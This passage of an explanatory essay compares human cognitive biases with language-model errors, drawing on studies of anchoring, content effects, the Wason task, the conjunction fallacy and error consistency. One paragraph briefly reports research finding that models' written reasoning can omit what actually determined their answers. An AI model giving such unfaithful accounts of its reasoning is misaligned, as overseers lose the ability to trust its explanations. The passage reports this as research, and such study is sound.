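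Bayesian teaching needs a task whose ideal answers can be computed. In the flight task, the researchers could list every possible user and specify how each would choose. To train a model in the same way not to let dice rolls affect the prison sentences it gives, they would first have to decide what the right sentence is, or settle for training it to give the same sentence whatever the roll.

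## Where does the comparison with human thinking fail?

The tests for anchoring, framing and the conjunction fallacy began as experiments on people, and AI researchers kept the names. If a model makes the same mistake as a person for the same reason, psychologists' explanations apply to the model too, and perhaps so do their remedies, such as taking more time to think. If the reasons differ, a developer who relies on those explanations will look for the wrong cause.

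### Networks trained on everyday problems

Some of the best evidence for a shared cause comes from networks trained without any human answers to imitate. According to the theory of ecological rationality, people learn in ways that fit the problems they usually meet, but nobody can list those problems. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 to generate realistic ones. For each task, the model generated two related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then 20 pairs of values. The researchers collected about 10,000 such tasks, and about as many that require sorting items into categories.

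They used these tasks to train neural networks by meta-learning, which teaches a network how to learn. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it learns each new task from the examples in its input. Such a network approximates Bayes' rule, with the mix of training tasks as its prior.

About three quarters of the invented numerical relationships were straight lines, mostly rising ones that passed near zero. People tend to expect lines like these, and the network learned the same bias. Its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. Beyond the range of its examples, its predictions were too low, as people's are. Its errors on a classic set of sorting problems followed the same order as people's, with the fewest when one feature, such as colour, decided the category and the most when it had to memorise every item.

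The researchers also tested choices between two options, the kind of problem that take-the-best was designed for. Networks trained on tasks with cues ranked by importance relied mainly on one cue. Networks trained on tasks where every cue pointed in a known direction gave the cues nearly equal weight. People switch between these strategies in the same way, depending on what they know about the cues. But networks trained on hand-made artificial tasks showed the same pattern, so this result doesn't depend on realistic tasks.

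Across 15 experiments, the networks reproduced many human patterns and usually predicted people's answers better than established psychological models did, though sometimes only by a small margin. In one sorting experiment, the network best explained an estimated 43% of participants, and an older rational model best explained 41%.

These results support the ecological account of people more than they support a likeness between people and language models. When Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly, the models predicted the participants' behaviour less well than the specially trained networks did. Claude 2 had learned from text written by people, so the tasks it invented may reflect human ideas of a typical problem, although the researchers checked many of the tasks' statistics against real data.

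### Believable conclusions

Language models do resemble people in how the content of an argument affects their logic. Told that all students read and that some readers write essays, many people wrongly agree that some students must write essays. The readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" is replaced by "are professors", people are much less likely to accept the argument, although its form is the same.

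*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The easiest task was to choose between two endings for a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models were usually right, and whether the correct ending matched their beliefs had no detectable effect on accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed. Their most common error was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

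The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The two cards to turn over to test the rule that every D has a 3 on the back are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five models the difference could be due to chance.

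People and models also tended to have trouble with the same arguments. The models were less confident about arguments that took people longer to judge, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for the type of argument and whether the model judged it correctly.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because models copy bad arguments that people wrote, or because they adapt to a world in which most of what they read is believable. If models copy, developers could remove the effect by removing the bad arguments from the training text, but if they adapt, even text without any errors could produce it, much as ordinary English led GPT-4 to decode "owl" as "own". A researcher could test this by training a model only on valid arguments, most of them with believable conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind but did not run any.

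Even where the models' accuracy resembled people's, the models could make different errors. On the Wason task, people often chose the two cards named in the rule. The models made this mistake less often but were more likely to choose a card the rule does not apply to, such as F. Part of this difference depends on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into choices.

### Human limits and machine limits

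Many explanations of human error start from the limits of the human brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people use the mental strategy with the best balance between good results and the cost of thinking. In simplified form, the best strategy $h^*$ is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of time and effort}]\big).$$

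Suppose a right answer earns 100 points. A careful method is right 95% of the time and takes 60 seconds, while a shortcut is right 85% of the time and takes 5 seconds. If each second subtracts one point, the careful method scores 35 points on average and the shortcut scores 80, so a person is right to use the shortcut and accept 15 errors in every hundred answers. If each second subtracts only a tenth of a point, the careful method scores higher, 89 to 84.5.

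This approach can explain why people often take the first option that is good enough, or why they give too much attention to the worst outcome of a flight. But people do not always strike the best balance. In some visual tasks, they spend more time collecting evidence than it is worth. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how closely people follow the principle.

A machine can face very different limits from a person. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) lists three limits that all people share: less than a million hours in which to learn, one brain with a fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Developers can give a machine more data or computing power, and can copy what one system has learned to another. GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths estimates would take more than 5,000 years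 to speak aloud.

Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to illustrate the effect of these limits. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer with an enormous table of solutions never needs more than 20 moves and does not need intermediate goals.

The cause of a human bias therefore affects whether we should expect a machine to share it. If the bias comes from the environment, a machine trained on similar data may well learn it, but a machine with plenty of time may not share a bias that comes from having too little. Jagadish and colleagues built few human limits into their networks, yet the networks reproduced many human patterns. This suggests that the environment explains much of the behaviour they studied.

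But language models have limits of their own. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in a word it received in chunks, a difficulty that no literate person has. Mukherjee and Chang report in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) that in a game of repeated reasoning, models worked through the calculation when they could and used a simpler rule when the load became too large. People also simplify under pressure, but the load at which a model does so depends on its design and training.

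### Puzzles with published answers

A model that has memorised a famous puzzle may also have memorised the mistake people usually make, so even a human-like error may be recalled from the training text. Most participants in the original experiments had never seen the puzzle.

Mukherjee and Chang tested for recall with variants of the Linda problem, asking each question 100 times in fresh sessions. When they changed only Linda's name, the model never made the conjunction error. They then had another copy of the model invent a woman's name, occupation and hobby, and write two sentences about the hobby. They told the model that this woman had written the sentences and asked whether she was more likely to have the occupation, or both the occupation and the hobby. It made the conjunction error in 73% of trials.

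In another version, the model had to pick which kind of person was more likely to have written the text, and it chose the conjunction in 96% of trials. This figure probably overstates the error, because the question can reasonably be read as asking how likely each kind of person is to write the text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nurses are keen gardeners, and 20 of those gardeners would write the text, compared with 9 of the other 900 nurses. The chance of writing it is then 20% for nurses who are keen gardeners and 2.9% for nurses overall. A model that compared these chances would choose the conjunction without breaking any rule of probability. The 73% result is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the perfect score on the renamed problem depended on a familiar format.

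In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks from psychology, including the Linda problem and the Wason task, and asked each question ten times. They separated the usual human errors from other errors, such as faulty arithmetic. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Right, with sound reasoning | Right, with faulty reasoning | Usual human error | Other error |
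|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 19% | 17% | 61% |

Most of the wrong answers differed from the ones people usually give. Easier versions of the puzzles, which help people, generally did not help the models. The models may have been more familiar with the original wording from training, although they rarely named the puzzle they were solving.

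The same model often gave different answers to the same question, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat as another kind of irrationality. But psychologists usually ask a person each of these questions only once, so those experiments don't measure how consistent people are.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks. In the study that Jhang cites, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule much less often than people did. The biases that remain don't always resemble people's. For example, Kraishan found that framing shifted seven models in the opposite direction from people.

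### The same success by different routes

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a new game in which people and recent models succeed about equally often. Each of the game's four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it half the time. The player gets 2 to 15 presses and must then name the button that favours red. Some buttons are blocked in some rounds, so players can't always press the one they want.

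By Bayes' rule, each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button, rather than any given other button, is the right one by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each green cuts those odds to a fifth. After two reds from one button, the probability that it is the right one rises from 25% to about 52%. If the next press shows green, the probability falls to about 18%, compared with 27% for each untried button, so an ideal player would switch to one of those.

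An ideal player wins 67.8% of games. People and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, both won about 61%. To find out why players fell short of the ideal, Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's presses but used Bayes' rule to choose the final answer. The table divides the gap from the ideal, in percentage points, between badly chosen presses and badly chosen final answers.

| | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost in the final choice |
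|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models at high effort, average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People gathered evidence well but used it less well, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. The total losses were nearly equal, at 7.3 and 8.0 points, so counting only wins would not have revealed this difference.

This experiment also shows that longer reasoning in a model need not work like the slow human thinking it resembles, which psychologists expect to correct intuitive errors. In the game, high reasoning effort reduced the losses from final choices by 10.9 points but the losses from presses by only 3.0. Gpt-oss-20b used more tokens to choose a press than to choose its final answer, yet its presses improved less.

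More reasoning made the models more like people in some ways. In one game at low effort, gpt-oss-20b kept favouring the button that had looked best early on, even when later presses suggested another was better. At high effort, it changed its answer. But the same network writes both the quick answers and the long ones, one token at a time, so there need not be a separate slow system. On Lampinen and colleagues' easiest task, a few worked examples were enough to turn one model's strongly biased answers into nearly perfect ones.

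The written steps may also leave out what determined the answer. Guiomar and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated reasoning differed from their internal processes. A model influenced by the dice in the shoplifting case might never mention them. People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too, but that is no reason to assume that the hidden causes are the same in people and models.

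### Comparing individual errors

Psychologists often compare average results, such as accuracy at each position in a list. But Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. The U-shaped recall curve is an example. An untrained network already has a U-shaped pattern of influence because of how its layers are connected, so that pattern can't come from silently repeating the first words, as people often do when they memorise a list.

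Checking whether people and models fail on the same items is more informative. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduces a measure of this called error consistency. It corrects for chance in the same way as the measure Goel and colleagues used for language models, but depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a person and a network each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81 pictures and both wrong on about one, so they should agree on 82. If they actually share four errors, they are both right on 84 pictures and agree on 88. Their error consistency is then

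$$\frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33.$$

Suppose two observers each classify 100 pictures with 90% accuracy. Their error consistency is 1 if they fail on the same ten pictures and 0 if they share only one error, the number expected by chance. The errors provide most of the information about whether the observers use the same strategy, because two accurate observers agree on most pictures even when their strategies differ.

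In experiments, image classifiers from 2020 made errors very similar to one another's, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. The researchers concluded that human and machine vision still used very different strategies. One such difference appears with Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with elephant skin, which people classify by shape and standard networks classify by texture.

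A high consistency score would not have proved that the strategies were the same. Two observers that work in completely different ways can both misidentify a blurred picture, and models with no common origin can choose the same plausible wrong answer on an exam. If the test was fair to both sides, low consistency is stronger evidence that their strategies differ than high consistency is that they are similar.

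### Comparisons that are unfair to machines

Developmental psychologists have long faced the problem of testing babies fairly. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, but their clumsiness hides this knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses this case to distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion).

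Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, and adapting the task to each where necessary. A person sees sharply only at the centre of the visual field, while a network may receive a whole photo in equal detail, so the two don't process the same image. A classifier may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels. If it labels a patch of visual noise an armadillo, the list may not have included "noise", and a fair test would give people the same list.

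A difference in performance can remain even when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This was better evidence of a real difference than a failure to speak would have been, because his vocal tract could not explain it.

Language models have performance problems of their own. A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models that can't answer such a test in the required format but may still give more probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. Similarly, the largest Llama 2 model gave no answer in 42% of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's trials, often because it refused, and a refusal reveals little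 about its logic.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers accept that a student may pass by cheating or fail from anxiety despite being well prepared, but with language models they usually consider only whether a success was undeserved. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid attributing human abilities to machines without enough evidence.

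Researchers can also compare machines with an idealised person, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where critics may expect a network to be nearly perfect but dismiss people's mistakes as slips. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that researchers have examined machines' scores much more sceptically than the human scores used for comparison.

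Most people in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance on the Wason task, even with realistic rules. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better, and only with realistic rules. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions. A model that fails the abstract task has therefore made a logical error, but the error doesn't distinguish it from people.

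Explanations that excuse a model's errors also need testing, since otherwise we could blame any failure on the format. When Mukherjee and Chang reminded their model that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the wider one, it corrected its answer. The model could therefore apply the rule when prompted, but had not done so unprompted. This ability doesn't help a user who gets the wrong answer, but it does help a developer, because training a model to use a rule it already has may be easier than teaching it a new one.
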